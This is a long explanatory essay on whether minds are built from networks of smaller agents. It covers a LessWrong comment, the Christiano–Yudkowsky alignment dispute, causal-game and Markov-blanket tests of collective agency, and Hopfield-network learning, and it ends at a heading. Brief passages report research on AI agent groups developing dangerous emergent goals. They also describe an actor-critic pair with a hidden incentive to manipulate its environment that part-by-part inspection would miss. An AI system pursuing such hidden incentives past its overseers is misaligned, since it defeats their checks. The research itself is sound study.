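# Whether intelligence is built from networks of smaller cognitive agents

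## What does the claim say, and what is it set against?

The network view of intelligence is that a capable mind is a combination of smaller, simpler minds. On this view, cells, animals and societies share a pattern in which parts that can each sense and respond form lasting connections, and the group then begins to sense and respond as a whole. Biologists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have proposed versions of this view. Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, for example, describes a single human mind as many small processes. The view suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do the cognitive tasks that people routinely do, might come from combining many limited components. People who hold the opposing view think a capable mind is a single integrated system, and they expect engineers to reach AGI by building one.

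Aleksi Liimatainen, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, stated the network view in one sentence of a comment. He wrote that when cognitive agents are connected in a network, cognitive agency appears one level higher "easier than expected". In his view, evolution has used this at many scales since early in the history of life. The comment appears under *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, which Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents, posted on 27 December 2023.

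### The comment and the dispute it joined

Kosoy weighs two positions on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Paul Christiano expects AI to improve gradually and puts much of his hope in experiments on existing systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps in capability and thinks nobody has a workable plan. In a reply to Kosoy's review, Yudkowsky wrote that neither experiments on weak, safe systems nor theory on paper would suffice. He urged humanity to "back off and augment", meaning that it should stop the research, raise human intelligence, and only then return to the problem.

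Liimatainen had once found this sensible. He now objected that the plan rests on a theory of intelligence that fits existing examples badly. His comment doesn't explain how this counts against the plan, but he comes close to doing so in other remarks on the forum. If existing intelligence works as he thinks, a large, informal network of researchers would handle a very hard problem better than a small, secret project. By the same reasoning, a programme to make individual brains smarter would target the wrong level.

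He rests the claim on five observations. First, gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes whose products switch one another on and off, show a form of memory. Second, the biologist Michael Levin studies cognition in living systems without neurons. Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes work on decision-making and memory in systems ranging from gene regulatory networks and groups of cells to collectives of animals. Third, researchers can train computer models of ecosystems, even to solve sudoku. Fourth, human culture and cognition have developed together over the long run in what looks to him like the same process. Fifth, traditional models of biological evolution face theoretical difficulties, which he does not specify.

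Of the five examples, the ecological one has the most explicit mechanism. In *Hebbian Learning Is More Common Than You Think*, a post online by June 2022, Liimatainen explains an idea he took from an interview with Richard Watson, a professor who studies learning in evolution. Natural selection acts on individuals, but as species adapt to stress, the relations between them also shift. Watson argues that these shifts follow Hebb's rule, a standard model of how brains learn, which strengthens the connection between units whose states agree. An ecosystem could then learn even though selection never favoured ecosystems that learn. Liimatainen says in the post that he had read only the abstract of the paper with the sudoku result.

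In the comment, Liimatainen calls the pattern a gestalt observation that he finds very hard to turn into an argument. He does not know how to show that it is more than pareidolia, the habit of seeing a face or figure in noise. This worry is serious because the five observations are evidence for different things. Gene networks and tissues without neurons may show that small parts can be cognitive. A trained ecosystem model shows that a network can learn, but not that it has a goal. Cultural trends show that groups gain abilities. Gaps in evolutionary theory support no particular replacement for it. All five observations also fit the pattern, and anyone could write an equally long list of networks that never became agents, such as commuter traffic and the customers of a supermarket. Only comparing the cases that fit with those that don't can distinguish a regularity from a lucky selection.

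### The basic terms

An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as using information to pursue a goal. A thermostat is a marginal case, since someone who knows only that it aims for 20 degrees and reads the room's temperature can predict when the heating will come on. A cognitive agent also senses, stores information and changes its behaviour as a result, however simply, like a cat that has learned the sound of the food cupboard. Coupling is a lasting connection through which the state of one unit affects another. Riders on a tandem bicycle are coupled because neither can change pace without changing the other's. A higher-level agent, or collective agent, is a group of agents that itself behaves as an agent, and forming one is called composition. A monolithic system, by contrast, is one integrated system, trained or built as a unit, that has all the relevant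 abilities itself, such as a single chatbot model that translates, writes code and drafts letters without calling on other programs.

If the bar for agency is low, the network view is almost trivially true. If one thermostat qualifies, so does a building full of thermostats on a common boiler, and learning that agents form agents is not very informative. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that AI researchers use the word far more loosely than students of human behaviour do, and adopts a standard of "functional agency". Among other conditions, the system must use information about its environment to choose actions toward an objective, and it must represent how actions lead to outcomes. A plain thermostat arguably fails the second condition, since nothing in it represents what a boiler does.

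Some researchers doubt that any such bar is absolute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whoever calls a system an agent has already made four commitments:

- a boundary between the system and its surroundings;
- a reference, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system causes its own actions;
- a principle for telling whether it meaningfully pursues a goal;
- a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

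The paper regards these choices as arbitrary, so the same object can be an agent under one set of choices and not under another. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes instead that, as an objective minimum, a system must take in information through some sensory mechanism and process it in a qualitatively different way from systems without agency. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) applies a behavioural test to groups, based only on whether ascribing agency to the group helps to predict what it does. This test seems the more useful starting point for comparing cells with companies, because although an observer still picks the description, whether the predictions come true does not depend on the observer.

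Levin and others have claimed that all intelligence is collective intelligence. This seems to imply an infinite regress, in which every agent consists of smaller agents. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of working notes on agents made of smaller agents, interprets Levin's version as a claim about degrees of agency. If one could score a system's agency with a number *x*, its subsystems would score *x* − *ε*, where *ε* is relatively small. After enough of these steps, the parts have hardly any agency left, so the regress ends without a sharp line between agents and non-agents.

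The notes also report a stricter proposal from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness. This means it responds strategically to its place in the wider world to advance its purposes. An employee passes this test, but a liver cell hardly does. Adopting it means reclassifying most of the biological evidence as showing that agents arise from parts that are not agents, as the rival view holds.

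### Four claims in one sentence

Liimatainen's sentence, together with the hope or fear that people attach to it for AI, contains four claims.

1. Existence: a group of agents can itself be an agent.
2. Ease: such groups form readily once their members are in contact.
3. History: evolution has built on this at many scales, from cells to societies.
4. AGI: artificial general intelligence may arise in the same way, from a combination of AI components.

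The claims about ease and history both presuppose the existence claim, but otherwise the truth of one settles little about the others. Groups might become agents only after long and delicate arrangement, as when the founders of a federation of states spend years on a constitution. The existence claim would then be true and the ease claim false. The history claim could be true without the ease claim, because evolution has had billions of years and a rare event can have enormous consequences. It could also be easy in principle for groups to become agents, even if selection made little use of this.

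A simulation by Benedikt Hartl, Sebastian Risi and Michael Levin (2024, *Entropy*) is relevant to the claim about history. It evolved a model of a developing body whose cell-like units could solve problems for themselves. The units' competence strongly affected the course of evolution, and the resulting systems coped well with changed conditions and even with a changed evolutionary objective. So if living parts are competent, their competence should affect evolution too. A simulation cannot show how competent real cells are, or how often their competence produced a new higher-level agent.

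The AGI claim is the most open to doubt of the four. Its best-known version is patchwork AGI, in which general ability first appears in a network of AI agents, none of them general alone. Inferring this from biology requires assuming that whatever lets living parts combine is also present in software. Liimatainen says that Levin describes larger selves as emerging "rather readily" in living systems, but that he cannot tell whether this is an evolved feature of biology or something implicit in cognition as such. AI agents from different developers would share this ability if it comes with cognition, but not if cells combine well because of a long history of natural selection. The AGI claim could also be true without support from biology, since engineers can deliberately design a working combination. If one large model reaches general ability sooner, the claim would be false even if the other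 three are true.

### What a group can do and what it pursues

A collective capability is something that a group can do and no member can do alone, whether or not the group has a goal. Shoppers and sellers in a street market arrive at prices that reflect more knowledge than any of them has, though nobody thinks the market has a goal. A collective goal is one that predicts what the group does, even if no member holds it. For example, a firm might defend its market share year after year although each employee cares only about wages. An observer who ascribes that goal to the firm will predict its next price cut, but one who interviews the staff may not.

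Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list emergent capabilities and emergent goals as separate instances of emergent agency. They warn that groups of AI agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that can't be ascribed to any individual agent. Capabilities and goals require different evidence. A team of AI agents shows a capability when it outscores a single agent on a test. To show that the team has a goal, a researcher would have to change the circumstances and find that the team adjusts its behavior to reach the same end. Liimatainen's comment uses the word "agency", which requires evidence of goals, but much of what people cite for the network view is evidence of capabilities.

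### Three readings of "easily"

"Easier than expected" names no one whose expectation it was, so as it stands nobody can test it. Three more definite readings are available.

Composition might be easy in the sense that it needs no designer. Units following their own local rules would form a higher-level agent without anyone arranging them into one. *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment* (2024) reports a model of this kind. Its units start with a minimal ability to respond to external stress. The modellers then add positive feedback on the timing of the responses, loosely similar to how weakly coupled oscillators synchronize. Collectives suddenly appear that respond to their own external stresses in the same minimal sense as the single units did, and the system's measured competence at solving problems rises. However, the researchers chose the feedback rule and concentrated on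 conditions under which the transition occurs, so the model shows that composition without a designer is possible but not how typical it is.

Another reading is that composition works across many kinds of coupling, including chemical signals, electrical contacts, competition for food, speech, and messages between programs. To test this, researchers could vary the coupling and count how often an agent results. Liimatainen makes a related and very strong claim, that any network of agents does Hebbian learning at the network level by default. Even if he is right, a network can learn without being an agent. His example is a hanging network of imperfect springs. A load stretches the network slightly, so it carries a trace of past loads. This is a kind of memory, but an engineer can predict the springs perfectly well without assuming they have a goal.

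The historical reading is that higher-level agents have arisen often in evolution. Biologists can count independent origins, but whether the count is high depends on the number of lineages and the time involved. A dozen origins would make composition common among a few hundred lineages but rare among many millions over billions of years. One of these readings can be true while another is false. A process might need no designer and still work with only one kind of coupling, or it might work with many kinds while few lineages ever meet the right conditions.

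### The rival view

Defenders of the monolithic view can accept that minds have parts, but they deny that the parts have to be agents. They attribute intelligence to the integration of the parts under one learning process. A computer can play chess although its transistors pursue no goals. Similarly, when a neural network is trained, one procedure usually adjusts all the connections to reduce a single measure of error. The connections come to work together, although none has a goal of its own. On this view, describing a mind as a collection of smaller agents is at best convenient, and giving its parts agency would add nothing to the mind as a whole.

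An argument in Kosoy's review points in the same direction, though she directed it at factored cognition, a safety proposal in which an AI system works in small steps and human overseers check each step separately. The proposal is inspired by formal proof, where checking every line amounts to checking the whole. Kosoy doubts that general reasoning has this structure. A reasoner runs experiments, builds models to explain the results and uses the models to decide what to do or think next. Following a complex informal argument may require learning something like a new language, which nobody can learn from a small piece of the text. If she is right, competence lies in a model of the whole problem, and a team whose members each see only a fragment will lack that model. The argument is weaker against networks whose members keep adjusting to one another, because the model might be spread over their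 connections, as the memory of a trained ecosystem is supposed to be.

The two sides also explain human origins differently. In a passage that Liimatainen quotes to dispute, Yudkowsky attributes the large gap between the accomplishments of humans and chimpanzees to a small improvement in architecture. Liimatainen suspects that the big amplifier was better communication, which turned human groups into more flexible learning networks and then upgraded the people in them. He says that a child raised as an ape becomes an ape. But he grants that changes in the individual came first and made the networking possible, and he adds that any variety of ape that could be raised as a human child would have taken off too. Real apes did not, so they lacked something that company alone could not supply. The two sides disagree about whether that was a general intelligence in the individual brain, which culture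 later put to use, or merely the capacity to join a network, which then produced the rest of the gap.

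## When does a group of agents count as a single agent?

A test for whether a group of agents can itself be an agent must work for tissues, firms and software alike. Many philosophers use a demanding test, which requires the members to share intentions. Under Christian List and Philip Pettit's less demanding test, a group qualifies if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both, even if its members share no beliefs or desires. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond, uses a behavioural test that depends only on successful prediction of what the group does, regardless of its internal workings. A jazz band improvising without a leader could pass this test, and so could partners with different interests, such as flowering plants and the insects that pollinate them.

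As it stands, this test is too easy to pass. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and a rational agent acts to get the highest number it can expect. If an observer picks the function that gives every outcome a 7, a brick in a wall always gets the highest possible score, so it counts as a perfectly rational agent. This description would fit anything the brick did, so it can't be used to predict what the brick will do.

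### Causal games

Jørgensen and colleagues repair the test with causal games. A causal game is a diagram of a situation with one or more decision-makers. Its nodes represent decisions, chance events and payoffs, and its arrows show how these influence one another. Each node is paired with a mechanism node, which holds the rule that determines the first node's value. For a chance event, the rule is a set of probabilities. For a decision, it is the decision-maker's policy.

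Policies can depend on one another. In the battle of the sexes, a standard game, two people choose separately between the opera and a football match. The first gets 2 points if both go to the opera and 1 if both go to the football, the second gets the reverse, and neither gets anything if they go to different events. There are three pairs of policies from which neither person gains by changing alone: both always choose opera, both always choose football, or each picks their own favourite two-thirds of the time. These pairs are called Nash equilibria, and a causal game uses such equilibria as its predictions.

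A decision-maker responds rationally to a utility function if its policy gives the highest expected utility available, whatever rules govern the rest of the game. Suppose two people choose between opera and football each night, and the first always goes to the opera. The first person does well as long as the second also goes to the opera. But if the second switches to football and the first still goes to the opera, the first was not responding rationally to the payoffs.

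To exclude the brick, Jørgensen and colleagues add a non-triviality condition: given the same immediate inputs, the decision-maker must behave differently under at least two settings of the surrounding rules. The brick fails, and so does a plain thermostat, which would still switch the boiler on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the boiler to cool the house. Taken literally, the condition requires only that behaviour vary, so a device that reacted erratically to its surroundings would still pass with the constant utility function. A useful description therefore also needs a utility function that rules some responses out.

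### Replacing a group with one decision-maker

The test for groups compares two models. The detailed model contains every member, while the simple one has a single decision-maker in their place. A kind of dictionary connects them. One half of it, written *τ*, translates outcomes, and the other half, *ω*, translates interventions, which are deliberate changes to the rules. For any intervention *y* that the dictionary covers, there are now two ways to make a prediction. One can apply *y* to the detailed model, find the equilibrium and translate the outcome. Or one can translate *y* first and let the simple model predict. The simple model is valid if both ways always give the same probabilities:

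P(*τ*(detailed outcome), given *y*) = P(simple outcome, given *ω*(*y*))

A model that meets this condition is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. The equation must hold both with and without interventions, so matching ordinary behaviour is not enough. For example, a shoal of stunned fish drifting down a river behaves like an agent that wants to reach the sea. If the current reversed, such an agent would swim against it, but the stunned fish would drift inland.

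### The actor and the critic

The clearest example in the paper is the actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The actor chooses actions, and the critic forecasts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's utility depends only on how accurate its forecasts are, measured by squared error. The actor's utility is the critic's forecast for the action it chose. Neither part has the true reward as its utility. The actor scores just as well if a high forecast turns out to be wrong, and the critic can score just as well by correctly forecasting a failure as a success.

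Suppose such a system steers a robot that can turn left or right, and that one of two rooms contains a charger.

1. Turning left leads to the charger room with probability 0.2, and turning right with probability 0.9. The robot gets a reward with probability 0.8 in the charger room and 0.1 in the other.
2. The most accurate forecast for left is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. For right it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A critic that minimises its error reports these numbers.
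3. The actor picks the higher forecast and turns right, which is also the action with the higher expected reward.
4. Someone now moves the charger, so that the two rooms swap their chances of reward. The critic's forecasts become 0.66 for left and 0.17 for right, and the actor turns left.

The same happens for any other odds. A model without the critic, in which one agent maximises expected reward, therefore predicts the right action under every change to the rooms or the rewards. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could view the pair as a single agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved it.

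A standard method for inferring incentives from such diagrams suggests that the actor and critic together have an incentive to manipulate the state of the world, although neither has one alone. This matters for safety because an inspector who examined the parts separately would miss that incentive. The pair's goal also depends on the connection between the parts. If an engineer froze the critic's forecasts before step 4, the actor would keep turning right, and the pair would no longer pursue the reward.

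### Fixed parts and shared goals

Facts about a group's members can sometimes rule out that the group is an agent. Proposition 16 of the paper applies to parts whose policies stay the same whatever rules govern the rest of the system. If a decision-maker in the simple model is made up entirely of such parts, it is at most a trivial agent, provided two conditions hold. Every setting of the simple model's rules must correspond to something one could do in the detailed model, and the translation of the group's inputs must never turn two different inputs into the same one.

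The proof is that parts with fixed policies always respond to the same inputs in the same way, so the group does too, whereas a non-trivial agent must sometimes respond differently. The condition on inputs rules out translations that lump several inputs together, because these could make a shift in the mix of inputs look like a change of policy. A building full of plain thermostats is therefore no more of an agent than one thermostat, if the model of the building keeps all their readings separate.

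This counts against the idea that coupling alone can turn anything into an agent, but the result depends on how one models the parts. A neuron's connections change in strength with use, for example, so its policy may be fixed if a modeller treats those strengths as inputs, but not if the modeller treats them as part of the policy. Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition as a first example and call for a fuller theory of when collective agency appears.

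Shared goals are not enough either. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 points if both choose 1, both get 1 point if both choose 0, and otherwise both get nothing. A single agent controlling both choices would always take the 2 points, but separate players can get stuck on 1 point, since neither gains by switching alone. The detailed model has two equilibria of this kind and the single-agent model has only one outcome, so the two don't match even though the players want the same thing. The models do match if each player reasons about the other, correctly assuming that the other will adapt to their choice.

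### Five countries and three ways of voting

A simulation in the same paper keeps the members fixed and changes how they are connected. It has 1,000 citizens in five countries, and each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the total for all five, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. Pollution at home is useful up to a point, and everyone suffers from the world total. The interventions lower *a* for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. The question is whether one can predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility of the same form.

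The researchers tried three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make it in their interest to report truthfully, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under a random dictator, it follows the preferences of one randomly chosen citizen. For each rule, the researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences change the countries' preferences, then tested it on 500 more. They compared it with a baseline that always predicts the outcome without any intervention or, for the random dictator, the average of such outcomes.

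| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under VCG, the country is exactly an agent by construction, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the utility assigned to the country. The small remaining error comes from imperfect learning. The median voting result is more informative, because the median vote did not have to behave like a single agent's choice.

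The random dictator fails because it has no goal that lasts from one vote to the next, and a model that gives a single forecast cannot predict who will be drawn. On each draw, the country follows one citizen's utility and is as rational as that citizen, but on the next it follows someone else's. The researchers had even given this model one parameter that the others had to estimate, to improve its chances.

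The citizens were the same under all three rules, so the difference must come from how their votes were combined. This is encouraging for the network view because a group can be an agent even when no member holds its goal, but it also shows that the right members are not enough without the right arrangement. Three rules chosen for illustration can't show how often real connections make a group an agent. The framework also covers only equilibria, not how a group reaches one, and learning agents sometimes cycle instead. The method can therefore support the claim that collective agents exist, but it provides little evidence about whether they form easily.

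### Agents as things with a boundary

Researchers in active inference start from boundaries instead of goals. Active inference is a theory of perception and action in which living things act to keep their sensations close to what they expect. It is part of the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed for self-organising systems in general. The boundary is a Markov blanket, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for networks of uncertain variables. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.

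*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a Markov blanket with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house. Movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and the neighbours telephone the owner if they hear it. The Markov blanket of "movement" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. Someone who knows the state of all four learns nothing more about the movement from the neighbours' calls.

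Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) applies the idea to whole systems. It divides the world into internal states, external states and a blanket between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, which external states influence, and active states, which they do not. Given the blanket, the inside and the outside are statistically independent:

P(internal, external | blanket) = P(internal | blanket) × P(external | blanket)

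*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) gives two intuitive examples of a boundary: the membrane around a cell, and the sensory receptors and muscles around a nervous system.

Blankets can lie inside one another. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) lists brains, organisms and communities as nested examples and adds that any system with a blanket can be shown to engage in active inference. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Kirchhoff and co-workers as calling any such system a rudimentary or sophisticated "agent". If that is right, a group becomes an agent as soon as it has a blanket of its own. But a blanket only limits which variables carry information about which others. Hot tea in a vacuum flask affects the kitchen almost entirely through the wall of the flask. Few people would call the tea an agent, so having a blanket is about as weak a test of agency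 as having a constant utility function.

### A boundary in the model or in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model in the way that contour lines are features of a map and not of the mountain, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between a system and its surroundings. In their view, much of the literature infers the second kind from the first without the extra philosophical premises this would need.

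Bruineberg and colleagues trace the slide to a simulation Friston published in 2013, in which particles drift in a thick fluid and affect their neighbours through short-range forces, some of them electrochemical. Friston recorded the electrochemical influences between particles and selected the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states. He then found the blanket by tracing their causes, their effects and the other causes of those effects. The blanket particles surrounded the eight like a cell membrane, and many readers took this as a model of how living things come to have boundaries. Bruineberg and colleagues find the ring unsurprising because the forces only work at short range. They also point out that the analysis ignored the mechanical forces between the particles, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a very different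 network.

Their main counterexample is the knee-jerk reflex. Nerve cells in the spine make the leg kick, and either a command from the patient's brain or a tap from a doctor's hammer can set them off. If the brain's command is the internal state, the hammer is another cause of the same effect and so belongs to the patient's blanket, the boundary between the patient and the world. Counting the spinal cells as internal makes the problem worse, because the blanket then also includes a passer-by who moves the leg by kicking it. A defender could add to the model the tendon through which the hammer acts on the nerve cells. This would move the blanket, but it would also support the objection that the blanket's location depends on which variables the modeller includes, since there is always a still closer cause to add.

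Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, answers that the two kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object in different settings, just as the number 1 is the same object among the natural numbers, where nothing lies between it and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. This answers the charge that Friston's blankets are a new invention, but not the charge that a boundary in a model may correspond to nothing outside it. Ramstead responds to the second charge by arguing that scientific models are useful fictions, and that a blanket is a model of a boundary that researchers can test against data and improve. Bruineberg and colleagues had already considered this reading and judged it less problematic but also less interesting. They also quote a 2019 paper in which Ramstead and others called their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological",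 meaning that they concern what exists. Ramstead replies that the word referred to building models of boundaries. If so, a blanket around a group of agents is worth drawing only when it improves predictions, which is again the behavioural test.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, argue that a principled use of the theory does not confuse the model with the world. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) repeats the defence but grants that the confusion "remains possible in principle". Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, place interpretations of Markov blankets on a continuum from useful fictions to real boundaries. *There is no “inference within a model”* is more sceptical than Bruineberg and colleagues,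 arguing that neither kind of blanket can settle where a mind ends.

A technical objection is just as important. Friston's early work assumed that a blanket arises, under some conditions, when the inside and the outside have no direct connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) examines two standard models of systems kept away from equilibrium, as living things are, and finds that blankets are hard to obtain in them. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) accepts this for small systems but argues that blankets are everywhere in large ones, so essentially all physical systems have them. This keeps the mathematics applicable, but if nearly everything has a blanket, having one can't distinguish an agent from a rock, or a team from a crowd.

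### Looking for agents in unlabelled data

All these tests require someone to decide first which variables belong to which candidate agent. In a recording from a simulated world, for example, a column labelled "player 1, position" already assigns that variable to player 1. Unsupervised agent discovery tries to do without such labels, so that it could also find agents that look nothing like a person or an animal.

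*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) also uses blankets, but to find objects in physical systems. It considers how a blanket behaves over time instead of a steady state, and counts two objects as the same type if their blankets have the same statistics. The paper notes that this makes an object's type specific to its environment, so the same object may count as a different type in new surroundings. This makes the method awkward to use for recognising one kind of agent across environments.

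A simple program for finding agents first discards variables that hardly change. It then groups the rest by mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For each group, it checks whether the variables inside are nearly independent of those outside, given the variables at the edge. The check has to allow some leakage, because an agent with a perfectly sealed interior could not learn. If a group fails, the program tries again with fewer, larger groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

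Trials with simulated controllers in a shared environment show how identifying agents statistically can go wrong. The program quickly merges agents that share resources, because they are no longer independent of each other. It doesn't test whether the merged group has a goal, so its output can't show whether it has found a higher-level agent or failed to tell two agents apart. It also merges agents that do exactly the same thing. A hundred identical solar panels in different places, all responding to the same sun, are classed as a single agent although no panel affects another. An unrecorded common cause can also make separate agents hard to tell apart. These problems are a reason for caution about every purely statistical sign of unity, including the information measures that researchers apply to gene networks and to groups of language-model agents.

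Observation alone often can't settle such cases. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) similarly criticizes Friston's blankets as so flexible that they obscure the difference between observing and intervening. It is easy to intervene on the solar panels. If someone shades half of them and the others change their settings to keep the total output steady, there is reason to think the panels form a collective agent with a target. If the others carry on as before, they are a hundred separate devices responding to the same sunlight.

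## How can coupled simple units learn what none of them represents?

A group of simple units can store and use information that none of its members has. The standard demonstration is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Each unit has only two states, +1 and −1, and all the information is in the strengths of the connections. If the connections also change slowly, the network gets better at solving problems, although nothing outside it rewards success. This is the most precise of the ideas behind the claim that higher-level agents form easily, because units that follow only their own interests can produce this learning without a designer.

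### How a network completes a pattern

Every pair of units *i* and *j* has a connection with a weight, *w*ᵢⱼ. A positive weight favours equal states and a negative weight favours opposite ones. Units update one at a time. Each multiplies the states of the others by the weights of its connections to them, adds up the results and adopts the sign of the total. The weights are symmetric, which means that *i* affects *j* exactly as strongly as *j* affects *i*. One can then assign an energy to every state of the network:

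*E* = −(sum over all pairs of *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ)

A pair of units lowers the energy when their states fit the weight between them and raises it when they don't. Suppose a unit's weighted input is *h*, but its current state has the opposite sign. Its connections then contribute +|*h*| to the energy. After it flips, they contribute −|*h*|, and no other pair has changed, so *E* falls by 2|*h*|. Because every flip lowers the energy and the network has a finite number of states, the flipping has to stop. The network settles in an attractor, a state that it reaches from many starting points.

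To store the pattern (+,+,−,−) in four units, set each weight to the product of the two states in the pattern. The weight is then +1 between the first and second units and between the third and fourth, and −1 for the other four pairs. Now start the network with an error in the second unit:

1. In the state (+,−,−,−), three pairs fit their weights and three clash, so *E* = 0.
2. The first unit's input is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so it stays at +. The third and fourth units each have an input of −1 and stay at −.
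3. The second unit's input is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it flips to +.
4. All six pairs now fit, and *E* = −6.

The network has completed a memory that no single unit stores, since each unit has only one state and three weights. The mirror image (−,−,+,+) fits all six weights equally well, so a starting pattern with three errors settles into the mirror image instead.

### How a network gets better at a problem

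Weights can also represent the constraints of a problem. For example, if guests are to be seated at two tables, friends can be linked by a positive weight and enemies by a negative one. If Ann likes Ben, Ben likes Carla, and Ann and Carla dislike each other, no seating suits everyone. With a hundred guests, there are many seatings in which nobody gains by switching tables alone, and most of them are mediocre. A network with fixed weights settles into one of these seatings and stays there.

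Watson, Buckley and Mills (2009), in *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, combined this settling with Hebbian learning, which people normally use to store patterns. The procedure has three steps, which the researchers repeat many times:

1. Set all the units to random states.
2. Let the network settle into an attractor.
3. Raise the weight slightly between units that agree and lower it slightly between units that disagree.

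The states are reset to random values in each round, but the changes to the weights accumulate. *Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems* (Watson, Buckley and Mills, 2011) describes such systems as self-modelling because they learn only from the results of their own earlier behaviour. It applies the method to problems equivalent to colouring a graph and dividing up tasks.

Reinforcing mediocre solutions can lead to good ones partly because, in problems made of many pairwise constraints, better attractors tend to have larger basins (the sets of starting points that lead to them). The network therefore reaches good solutions more often, which strengthens them more and makes the network reach them more often still. But this feedback could only bring the network back to the best solution it had already found.

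Generalisation explains the rest. *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) recounts that a network that stores many patterns develops "spurious memories", attractors that match none of them. These are a nuisance when the network is used to recall patterns, but researchers in the 1990s noticed that above a certain number of patterns the network begins to capture the statistical structure that the patterns share. If the patterns are imperfect solutions to one problem, a spurious memory can combine the parts that are right in many of them.

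The clearest test is in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, by Watson, Mills and Buckley. One of their networks has 100 units in 20 modules of five, with weights of 1 within a module and 0.01 between modules. Once a module has settled, each unit receives an input of size 4 from its own module and at most 0.95 from the other 95 units, so the rest of the network can't flip it. Each module can therefore settle at all + or all −, which gives over a million attractors. The two best are those in which all the modules agree.

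The weak links still have a small effect. While a module is settling, a unit whose four neighbours are evenly split will follow the rest of the network, so modules end up agreeing slightly more often than chance would predict. Hebbian learning accumulates this slight excess over many rounds until the links between modules are strong enough to line them up. The basin of the best state can thus grow before the network has ever been there. The researchers averaged the results over 100 independent runs:

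| Measure | Fixed weights | Slowly changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds until the network first reaches a best state | 1,009.8 | 75.9 |
| Share of rounds that end in a best state | 0.08% | 95.8% (after 150 rounds of learning) |

They also tried a network of 120 units with random links, about eight per unit, half of them positive and half negative. After 500 rounds, the attractor it reached most often was better than 99.56% of those it had found before learning.

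Each weight in the network has a fixed part, which represents the problem, and a learned part, which starts at zero. Both parts affect how the units behave, but only the fixed part counts towards the score, so changing the weights through learning doesn't make the problem easier. Each arrangement scores the same before and after learning, and the scores rise only because the network reaches better arrangements.

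### Why selfish units follow Hebb's rule

Watson and colleagues show that self-interest is enough to produce Hebb's rule in the units, so the model can apply to groups that form without a designer. A unit's payoff is the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ over its connections. If it changes one weight by Δ*w* while all the states stay the same, its payoff changes by Δ*w* × *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ. This is a gain only if Δ*w* has the same sign as *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, so a self-interested unit raises its weights to units it agrees with and lowers its weights to units it disagrees with, which is Hebb's rule. A shopkeeper follows the same rule, knowingly or not, when she buys more from the suppliers whose delivery times already suit her.

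The derivation assumes that units respond only to their immediate payoff. Someone who puts effort into a difficult relationship because it may benefit them next year is strengthening a link that currently clashes, which is the opposite of what Hebb's rule prescribes. So the result applies best to species under natural selection, which has no foresight, and less well to people and firms that plan.

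The mechanism also doesn't make every selfish group cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If the game is played once, mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium, so learning has no better one to strengthen. Watson and colleagues say that learning would neither help nor harm there. Their mechanism helps a group choose among several stable arrangements, which is a common problem in social life but not the hardest.

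### Ecosystems as learning networks

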